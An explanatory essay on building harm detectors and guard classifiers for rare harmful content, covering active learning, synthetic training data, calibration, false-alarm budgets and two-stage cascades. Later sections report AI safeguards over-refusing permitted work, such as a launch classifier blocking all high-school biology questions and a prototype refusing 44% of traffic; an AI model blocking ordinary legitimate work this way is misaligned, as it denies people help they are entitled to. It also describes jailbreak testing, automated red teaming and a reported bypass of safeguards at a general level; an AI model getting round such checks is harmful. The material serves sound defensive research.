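In active learning, the model being trained helps to choose which cases people label next. Markov and colleagues used it to find rare harm in OpenAI's traffic, by repeating four steps:

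1. Draw a large random sample of traffic, mask personal information and score every item with the latest model.
2. Select items in three ways: some at random, some at random from those scoring above a threshold for a category of harm, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. Combine the selections and weight them by the square root of the number of items that share certain metadata. A group with a hundred times as many items then gets only ten times the weight.
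4. Have people label the selected items, add them to the training data and train a new model.

Markov and colleagues tested the method by running three rounds with it and three with purely random selection, both starting from the same 6,000 public examples. In each round, the model scored 500,000 items and people labelled about 2,000.

| Category | Share of random selection | Share of active-learning selection | Ratio |
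|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | 12 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

The largest ratio is the least certain because it compares only two hateful threats, 0.03% of about 6,000 labelled items, with about 40 from active learning. But the ratio was at least ten in all eight categories, and active learning improved detection more in every one.

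The random selections are still necessary because neither of the other two methods will select a new kind of harm that the model scores near zero. If that harm makes up 0.01% of traffic and people label 700 random items per round, they would need about 14 rounds, on average, to find one example.

OpenAI also audited the labels. For each category, an auditor relabelled ten random items that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model gave a probability above 50%. The first ten could reveal items that annotators had wrongly marked, and the second ten could reveal harm that the annotators had missed. The researchers then calculated the annotators' F1, treating the auditor's labels as correct. This audit can't detect harm that both the annotators and the model overlook.

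To find labelling errors in the training data, the researchers split it in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. They flagged every item whose label disagreed with the model's prediction and audited a random portion. If more than 30% of those labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged items.

### Searching near known harm

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is more recent than OpenAI's four-year-old account. It describes a search for ads that are offensive only when shown for a particular query. Its example is an ad for a "night out" dress shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation.

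The search starts from ads that people have labelled offensive. A program links ads with similar images and landing pages, then spreads the "offensive" label along the links. Ads that score above a threshold become starting points for collecting borderline pairs of queries and ads. People labelled several thousand of these pairs to help train a large Gemini model. That model then labelled millions more for a small model fast enough to run on live searches. Google samples both ads it has shown and ads its filters have rejected. Training a detector only on the ads shown would leave out the offensive ones that the filters already catch.

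The new detector cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous one, at the same false positive rate. Google replaced most of the system at once, so the search may account for only a small part of that improvement. Oversampling had helped the old detector only marginally and often amplified errors in its few positive labels.

Evidence from the social network Bluesky also suggests that searching for posts similar to known harmful ones is worthwhile. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that human annotators judged nearly 35% of posts similar to already moderated ones to be unsafe, and that the platform had missed them. A random search would find a far lower proportion of unsafe posts, though the method favours variants of harm that moderators have already recognised.

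Searching for false alarms can be just as useful. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector trained at IBM on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. The detector was 97% accurate on other posts from those forums, but on 20,000 items from IBM's own chatbot logs, its precision was 30% and its recall 36%. The researchers then ran it on chatbot logs, had people check what it flagged, and added the false alarms to the training data as a third class, "neutral".

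The published rates imply that the logs contained 89 positives. The first detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms, while the retrained one caught 83 and raised 18. The rise in recall is surprising, because the added log examples were all harmless. Perhaps the first detector had learned to tell the two forums apart rather than to recognise self-harm. Any overlap between the training and test logs would make the improvement look larger than it was.

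### Keeping a record of the selection

Epidemiologists also enrich their samples with likely positives, but they record how likely each person was to be chosen. Suppose 10,000 people complete a short questionnaire and 1,000 appear to be ill. Doctors examine all 1,000 and find that 300 are. They also examine a random 900 of the other 9,000 and find nine more ill people. Each of those nine represents ten people, so the estimated total is 390, a prevalence of 3.9%. Ignoring the selection would give 309 ill people among 1,900, or 16%.

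Fraud investigators mainly examine payments that have triggered an alert. If they never check a random sample of the others, they have no equivalent of the nine patients in the example, and they learn about missed fraud only when a cardholder complains. A bank could fix this by sending investigators a small random share of the payments that triggered no alert.

AI developers need the same records to correct a detector's probabilities. A search guided by scores is more likely to select some items than others, so the single correction for random undersampling doesn't work. Each item instead needs a weight of one divided by its probability of selection.

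Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest. In production, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small constant that gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. Suppose two posts have 1,000 views each, one has a risk score of 0.9 and the other 0.01, and ε is 0.001. The riskier post is then 82 times as likely to be drawn, and each draw of it counts for 82 times less in the final estimate. Pinterest uses these samples for measurement, but the same weights would work in training.

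Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being selected. OpenAI's rule selects only the items with scores closest to 0.5, so the random part of the sample has to represent all the others. Very unequal weights also make estimates less precise, because a few items dominate the result. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise favouring high-risk items only as much as needed to find enough positives.

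### Writing instead of interpolating

SMOTE can create a new payment record by interpolating between two existing ones, but sentences can't be interpolated directly. A program can average a model's numerical representations of two texts, but the result may not correspond to anything a person would write. A language model can instead write new text, and it can be told what to vary, so its examples need not lie between existing ones.

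Synthetic patient records and payments are easier to check than synthetic text. A program can reject a patient record whose discharge date is before its admission date, or a card payment above the card's limit, but no such rule can establish whether a paragraph is a realistic threat. For all three types of data, a generator that has learned only from known cases is likely to miss kinds of cases that nobody has recorded.

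OpenAI used language models to write examples in 2022, when it had almost no data on self-harm. Its prompts combined randomly chosen details, such as the narrator's age, the type of text, the writing level and a word that had to appear. For other rare categories, the researchers put real harmful examples in the prompt and had people label the results.

An early detector had confidently classified the words "black women" as hateful, so the researchers also built contrasting examples to correct this error. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", which made a harmless one. Neither the insult nor the group name was enough on its own to predict the label, so the detector had to learn the combination.

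The table shows the AUPRC on OpenAI's own traffic as the researchers added 69,000 curated synthetic examples and then 60,000 labelled examples from that traffic.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | With synthetic examples added | With real examples also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
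| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

In seven of the eight categories, the real examples brought the larger gain, even though the researchers added fewer of them and added them last.

In another test, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as their whole labelled dataset contained. They labelled each one according to what the prompt had asked for, without anyone reading it. Adding these examples made the detector worse. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but mostly when researchers started with only a handful of labelled examples.

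### Training data from a constitution

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers largely on synthetic text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, for example, the list forbids acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explaining high-school chemistry.

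A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second step removed refusals. Other programs paraphrased and translated the texts, or added known tricks for evading safeguards to them. In automated red teaming, a model read descriptions of such tricks and invented new attacks. The researchers also added ordinary harmless texts, collected from contractors rather than users.

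The main advantage is speed, because developers can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new data. More training data and more kinds of rewriting generally increased the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. With the guard, the chatbot blocked 95% of attacks that used techniques left out of training, compared with 14% without it.

The researchers built those attacks themselves, but an earlier version of the guard also held up against human testers. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one method that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. However, that version refused far too many legitimate requests to be usable. Synthetic examples can evidently train a strong guard. Real traffic may still improve it, since Cunningham and colleagues name data closer to production traffic as a possible next step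 in their paper on the guard's successor.

### Harmless twins

If only harmful examples mention chlorine gas, a detector can score well in training by flagging those two words. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes an open version of the constitutional method that pairs harmful prompts with harmless twins to prevent this. A twin keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose, so a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect accelerants. Of the about 1.26 million training and test prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden subject, and 17% are ordinary requests.

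The developers apply disguises such as role play and code formatting to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the disguise doesn't reveal the label. They also keep each prompt, its twin and all their translations together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the detector could pass the test by recognising a topic it had already seen.

Translation can also create a shortcut. For an early version of the guard, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as dangerous. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. King and Zeng warned about this problem, which can arise when researchers select positives and negatives in different ways. Translating the harmless prompts too gives the guard examples of both kinds in every language.

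### Variety and style

Chu and colleagues' test in Taiwan was too small to show whether synthetic prompts helped. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, more informative experiment on hate speech in *PersonaHate*. They had eight language models write short monologues about 34 groups of people in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, some based on real hateful posts and the rest taken from a general collection. Six automatic judges voted on each text, and it counted as hateful if at least four agreed that it was. The researchers then trained the same detector on different selections, each half hateful, and averaged its F1 over four outside benchmarks.

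| Training examples | Language models used | Groups covered | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.645 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 0.708 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 0.726 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.724 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 0.764 |
| 67,000 | 8 | 34 | 0.776 |

Two thousand varied examples worked as well as 10,000 less varied ones. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for classifiers that identify what a user wants. A wider range of writing styles kept them from learning shortcuts.

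The benefit for detecting hate speech written by people depended on the model's earlier training. Zhang and colleagues further trained four detectors that had already learned from existing hate-speech or toxicity data. Their F1 rose by an average of 0.083 on the one benchmark written by language models but by less than 0.005 on the three written by people, and one detector's F1 on a set of tweets fell from 0.908 to 0.846. Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, gained 0.07 to 0.08 on all four benchmarks. Synthetic data therefore seems most useful to developers who have little real data, as OpenAI's experience also suggests.

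New topics are one such case. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled examples about recent targets of hate, such as people who wear masks or get vaccinated. Training on them raised one existing detector's F1 on a benchmark of these topics from 0.632 to 0.699, and another's from 0.611 to 0.727.

The choice of language model also determines what is missing from a generated dataset. Claude 3 Haiku produced usable text for only 12% of the prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 99%. A dataset written by a model that often refuses will probably lack the worst material, which is one reason to use a model without safety training.

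Even a model that is willing to write harmful examples may not write them as a person would. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely. On a combined measure of politeness, meaning and fluency, the model trained on human insults scored 0.481, and those trained on machine-written insults scored 0.322 to 0.459. The researchers attribute the gap to the narrow vocabulary of the machine-written insults, because one generator used the same swear word more than 15,000 times. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because one synthetic dataset contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, and the model trained on it scored only 0.338. All these models were trained to rewrite text, so a model trained to detect harm might suffer less from synthetic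 examples.

Paraphrasing may also leave a post with a label that no longer fits. When Zhang and Ren had a program paraphrase their Reddit posts, the original detector's recall fell from 96% to 70%. They attribute the drop to differences between human and machine text, since nearly all the paraphrases scored as close in meaning to the originals. But in one of their published examples, the paraphrase dropped the writer's statement about feeling alone and kept the label "self-harm". Someone should therefore check a sample of paraphrases before they enter the training data, even if their similarity scores are high.

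## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

A threshold can be based on how serious each kind of error is, a limit on false alarms, the number of cases staff can review, or the share of harm the detector must catch. Developers of guard models mostly set a limit on false alarms, because they can measure those on ordinary traffic but can't easily measure misses there. Anthropic's reported refusal rates fell from about 44% of traffic for a 2025 prototype to 0.05% for a system it tested in December 2025. The classifiers, their training data and the rules they enforced also changed, so only part of the fall came from better thresholds.

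### Four rules, one detector

Suppose a guard model scans a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, and its developer can choose among four thresholds.

| False positive rate | Recall | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 49,950 | 990 | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 9,990 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 999 | 800 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 100 | 500 | 83% |

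A developer who wants to catch 99% of harmful exchanges has to accept the 5% false positive rate, which means about 50 false alarms for every harmful exchange caught. Medical screening often starts from a minimum recall like this, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second examination. It is hard to show that the detector meets the minimum, because even if it flags 99 of 100 harmful test cases, its true recall could still be as low as 95%.

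If the developer can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, Elkan's rule gives the threshold. When a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the 1% setting has the lowest total error of the four, equivalent to 14,990 false alarms, compared with 20,999 at the 0.1% setting and over 50,000 at the other two. The rule suits banks and doctors, who can more easily weigh one error against the other.

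With a false-alarm budget, the developer instead decides what share of harmless exchanges the guard may flag, say 0.1%, and accepts the resulting recall. Radar engineers have long set thresholds this way, as Berlin notes, and it is now the usual choice for guard models.

Review capacity matters most where people check every alert, as they do on many fraud teams. A team that can read 600 exchanges has to use the 0.01% setting, even if the next few hundred would also be worth reading. If traffic doubles and the team doesn't grow, the threshold must rise and recall will fall, even though the detector is as good as before.

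Whichever rule a developer uses, the choice of threshold implies how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Moving from the 1% setting to the 0.1% setting avoids 8,991 false alarms but misses another 150 harmful exchanges, which makes sense only if a miss is no worse than about 60 false alarms. Few people would accept that ratio for weapons instructions. A developer with a 0.1% budget should therefore check the ratio it implies, and may find that they need a better detector or a larger budget.

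### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule works only if a score of 1% means a 1% chance of harm. Developers therefore often recalibrate the scores on labelled cases held out of training, usually by Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score s:

probability = 1 ÷ [1 + e^−(a·s + b)]

The developer chooses the a and b that make the observed labels most likely. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the cases by score and uses each case's label, 0 or 1, as its initial estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one after it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and continues merging neighbours until no estimates are out of order. Suppose six cases, sorted from lowest score to highest, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth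 are out of order, so both become 0.5, and the final estimates are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

With few positives, isotonic regression is least reliable at the extremes. If the highest-scoring case in the calibration data is harmful, the method gives a probability of 100% to every future case with that score, perhaps based on one example. It gives a probability of zero to every case scoring below the lowest-scoring positive, so the cost rule would never flag those cases, however bad a miss would be. The estimates in between can also be imprecise. A group of 3,000 cases with three positives gets a probability of 0.1%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.29%.

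Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, so single cases matter less. But a handful of positives largely determines the slope of the whole curve, and an error in the slope causes larger errors in the log-odds towards the tails. Suppose the slope is 20% too steep and the curve is correct at one score. Where the true log-odds are 5 lower than at that score, the curve puts them 6 lower, which understates the odds of harm by a factor of 2.7. The curve may also have the wrong shape, and a few positives in the tail are too few to detect this.

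### Counting false alarms

Setting the threshold from a false-alarm budget avoids this problem because it requires no harmful examples. The developer scores a large sample of harmless exchanges and sorts them. With a million exchanges and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold is roughly the 1,000th-highest score.

The sample has to be large because false alarms are rare too. If the true false positive rate is p and the sample contains n independent harmless cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]. To keep that margin within a fraction r of the rate itself, the developer needs

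n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (r² × p)

For a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and a margin of 10%, this is about 770,000 harmless examples. Berlin rounds 1.96 up to 2, which gives 800,000. Either way, the developer needs to observe nearly 400 false alarms, which takes longer when they are rarer. A margin of 25% would require only about 123,000 examples. A developer who set a threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate using 10,000 chats would have only ten false alarms to rely on, and the true rate could be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.18%.

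These figures assume independent examples, so a developer needs more if many of them come from the same users.

### A score that keeps its meaning

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, argues for fixing the false positive rate because security teams retrain their detectors often. Attackers change their methods quickly, while harmless traffic changes slowly. Each retraining shifts the raw scores, so a threshold that flagged one legitimate payment in a thousand last month may flag one in a hundred today. Raw scores can also be hard to interpret. In Berlin's fraud model, a threshold of 0.0207 gave a false positive rate of 0.1%, and lowering the rate to 0.01% required a threshold of 0.9993.

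Berlin's remedy is to convert the raw scores to a fixed scale after every retraining. On this scale, 0.3 always means a false positive rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%, so a bank can keep the same thresholds when the model changes. Berlin fitted the conversion to 59,706 honest payments and tested it on another 139,315. At the 0.1% setting, the model flagged 0.1005% of the test payments. At the 0.01% setting, it flagged 13, or about 0.009%. This is close to the target, but with so few flagged payments the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%.

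At the 0.1% setting, the model caught about 200 of the 241 frauds in that test and raised 140 false alarms. Because there were so few frauds, its recall of 83% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, far more than the false positive rate is. Recall could also collapse after an update while the false positive rate stayed fixed, so Berlin requires each new version to pass a separate recall test.

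One scale can also have separate thresholds for several actions. Berlin gives the example of blocking at 0.1%, raising an alert at 1% and escalating at 10%. Actions that do more harm to an innocent person need stricter thresholds, and reporting a user to the police is far more harmful than interrupting a chat. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning violence and a detector can identify half of them. For half of the company's reports to be correct, the detector may wrongly flag only one harmless user in 200,000. Measuring that rate even to within 50% would take about three million harmless users. A company that reports users would therefore need people to read the conversations first, and it would still not report the half of users planning violence that the detector missed.

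### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

Anthropic's weapons classifiers have used very different thresholds over time. Sharma and colleagues put robustness first in the prototype that human testers tried, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

For the next version, they used a false-alarm budget. They tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the model's output. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, within three limits:

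- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats;
- at most 5% false positives on single WildChat questions;
- at most 5 points more false positives than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

The resulting system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points above the chatbot's own refusal rate on 5,000 random conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

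The new version covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's subject matter, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 44%. This improvement doesn't come from thresholds alone, because the researchers had also greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects and the variety of the training data.

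Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.38% as the earlier system's refusal rate and compare it with the 0.05% that their own system flagged between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Their system ran in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic but normally doesn't act on it. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because a system of the older type that Cunningham and colleagues built themselves had a production refusal rate of only 0.073%.

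| System | Refusal rate in production | Computing cost (older type = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Older type, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Its main advantages were that it cost far less to run and that human attackers had the least success against it.

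The table also shows that a threshold set on a public dataset can produce a different refusal rate in production. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production one system's refusal rate was about three quarters of that and the other's was less than half. Developers can use WildChat to choose a starting threshold, but they need to test it on their own traffic to find out how many users a guard will interrupt.

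### Two tests in a row

Cunningham and colleagues avoided most of the computation by testing in two stages, as doctors do when they give everyone a cheap screening test and then give a better one to those who test positive. Suppose 500 of 100,000 people have a disease. The screening test has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the confirmatory test has 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

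| Test | People tested | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 100,000 | 475 | 4,975 | 9% |
| Confirmatory | 5,450 | 466 | 50 | 90% |

Together, the tests wrongly flag 0.05% of healthy people. The screening threshold can be low because a false alarm leads only to another test. But the confirmatory test can't find the 25 ill people whom the screening test missed, so screening needs high recall.

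The December 2025 system had similar proportions. Its probe monitored the guarded model's internal activity and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then refused 0.05% of traffic, fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on. The probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

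In their earlier cascade, which used a small classifier instead of a probe, they chose the two thresholds by different rules. The small classifier had to meet a minimum recall, set to catch the vast majority of known attacks. The larger one had to keep false alarms on WildChat to at most 0.1%. This seems sensible, because a false alarm by the small classifier only uses some computing, while one by the larger classifier interrupts a user.

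The comparison with medicine is inexact because a confirmatory medical test often examines something new, such as a tissue sample after an X-ray, while Anthropic's larger classifier examines the same exchange as the probe. The final score also combines both results, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier, so a very high probe score can still cause a refusal when the classifier's score is lower.

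### When both tests make the same mistake

The medical example assumes that a healthy person who triggers the screening test is no more likely than anyone else to trigger the confirmatory one. In practice, whatever misleads one test often misleads the other. If the tests have false positive rates f₁ and f₂, and their false alarms have a correlation of ρ, the share of healthy people who trigger both is

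f₁f₂ + ρ × √[f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)]

Even a weak correlation removes much of the benefit.

| Correlation between false alarms | Combined false positive rate | Healthy people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 50 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 266 | 64% |
| 0.44 (the maximum) | 1% | 995 | 32% |

At the maximum, the screening test also flags everyone the confirmatory test would wrongly flag. Screening then saves money but prevents no false alarms. Correlation has one benefit that the table leaves out. If both tests tend to detect the same ill people, the second test misses fewer of those the first one caught, and combined recall can rise from 93% to as much as 95%.

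Anthropic's cascades may be close to this maximum. A single classifier run on every exchange refused 0.038% of production traffic. In the cascade, a small classifier passed only about 10% of traffic to a larger one, but the refusal rate was still 0.036%. If the two classifiers' decisions had been unrelated, refusals should have fallen about tenfold. The comparison is rough because the systems used different underlying models and some of the refusals were presumably correct, but it suggests that the extra stage greatly reduced computation while barely reducing false alarms.

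Compared with a small classifier, a probe may make errors that are more independent of a larger classifier's. On jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

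This evidence comes from attacks, so it covers harmful content that both stages miss, not harmless content that both wrongly flag. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. If the larger classifier in the second stage also tends to wrongly flag these questions, it will clear too few of them, and chemists and biologists will get most of the remaining false alarms.

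### Fable 5 at launch

Biologists got false alarms when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), most requests about biology and chemistry would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company put coverage and robustness ahead of precision to launch sooner. In effect, the company set a minimum recall and accepted the resulting false alarms.

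A false alarm does less harm when the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, which justifies a lower threshold. But developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API had to set up this fallback themselves, so the same threshold did more harm to those who hadn't.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rates were very high in some subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test using exam questions, breaks down its results by subject.

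| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fifteen questions per subject is very few, and the testers took the first fifteen in each set, but the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance. A developer who sets one false-alarm limit for all traffic can easily meet it and still make the product useless for one profession. Separate limits for each subject would prevent this, though each would need its own large sample of harmless questions.

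The test counts a blocked question about natural selection as a false positive because the question is harmless. But the classifier was working as intended, since Anthropic's rule at the time was to block almost all biology. A higher threshold might not have helped much. A classifier that has learned to recognise biology may score a question about giraffes as high as one about toxins, and then no threshold can separate the two. Anthropic had to change what the classifier was meant to detect.

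### A moved threshold or a new definition?

In a post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic distinguishes the definition of harm from the threshold. The definition divides requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as writing code to exploit a software flaw, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign use such as debugging. The classifiers should block prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The width of this margin depends on the threshold, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

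A wider safety margin catches more attacks and interrupts more legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier that the company trained after Amazon researchers found a way around the original safeguards. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

The August change to the biology safeguards involved much more than the threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

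It isn't entirely clear what the 85% measures. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, which would include correct ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither gives the number of fallbacks before or after, so readers can't work out how many users the safeguards still interrupt.

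Users had good reason to want the change. *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) mentions reports of harmless requests that stopped sessions mid-task. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic defends the broad block by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. For people who never ask about biology, the broad block was better than a delay.

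In September, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the safeguards still block such searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have to work from because they often lack the source code.

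Changing the rules can reduce the number of blocked requests without making the classifier more accurate. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests a day: 400 forbidden searches for flaws in source code, 200 other forbidden requests and 400 harmless ones. If the developer permits the source-code searches and the classifier stops blocking them, blocks fall to 600, but all 400 false alarms remain. If retraining then halves the false alarms, blocks fall to 400. The total reduction is 60%, two thirds of which comes from the rule change.

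Anthropic's real proportions may be quite different. But according to the system card, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less purely defensive work than Fable 5 in a sample of real traffic that a language model graded. This is better evidence than the 60% figure that the classifier became more precise, because the rules had always permitted most of this work.

These announcements don't give a miss rate for biology. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean 90% or 99.9%. For cybersecurity, the system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" an internal test of harmful requests, so they missed almost nothing in it. A test that easy can't reveal a small loss of recall or measure misses among attacks its designers didn't think of.

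Anthropic could separate the effects by labelling each request in a sample under both the old and new rules, then running both the old and new classifiers on that sample. If the new classifier flagged fewer harmless requests and just as many harmful ones under the same rules, it would be more accurate. If it flagged fewer of both, Anthropic might only have raised the threshold.

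## What do wrong labels do when harmful examples are rare?

When harm is rare, most of the examples labelled harmful can be harmless even if 99% of all labels are right. Resampling and class weights then magnify these errors. Several methods can correct for bad labels, but each relies on assumptions about how the errors arise. Language models now label much of the data for guard models, and their labelling errors violate most of those assumptions.

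### One wrong label in a hundred

Suppose a labeller with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate goes through a million exchanges, of which 0.1% are harmful.

| Label | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Harmless | 100 | 989,010 | 99.99% |

About 1% of the labels are wrong, and nearly all of the wrong labels are on exchanges labelled harmful. The 100 harmful exchanges that the labeller missed hardly affect the harmless class. The labeller would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% for 90% of the exchanges it labels harmful to actually be harmful.

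Oversampling to balance these classes repeats every exchange labelled harmful about 91 times. The training set then contains about 907,000 copies of harmless exchanges mislabelled as harmful, and the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to 46%. A class weight of 91 has the same effect on the loss.

The damage depends on where the errors fall. If every harmless exchange is equally likely to get a wrong label, the errors raise all the scores but don't change how a perfect learner would rank the exchanges. But real errors tend to cluster. Suppose 5,000 of 20,000 harmless questions about chemistry homework are wrongly labelled harmful. A model trained on the original data would learn that a quarter of such questions are harmful and, with a cut-off of 0.5, would flag none of them. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds by 91, so the model would score all the questions at about 97% and flag every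 one.

Wrong labels in the test set can also make a good detector look bad. A perfect detector would flag only the 1,000 harmful exchanges, which include just 900 of the 10,890 that the labeller marked harmful. Its measured recall would be 8%, while a detector that reproduced all the labeller's mistakes would score 100%.

### Patients whom nobody biopsies

Doctors can often check a screening result against a better test, but mostly do so for patients who screened positive. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer.

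| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Ill among the biopsied | Estimated ill among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Judging by the biopsied patients alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%, and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people, a specificity of 58%. The Begg-Greenes correction, which takes its name from two statisticians, applies the illness rate among the biopsied patients in each row to everyone in that row:

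recall = n₁r₁ ÷ (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal scans, and r₁ and r₂ are the cancer rates among those in each group who had a biopsy. The scan found 67 of an estimated 117 cancers, so its recall was 57%, and its corrected specificity was 91%. The uncorrected figures wrongly suggest that the scan is sensitive and raises many false alarms.

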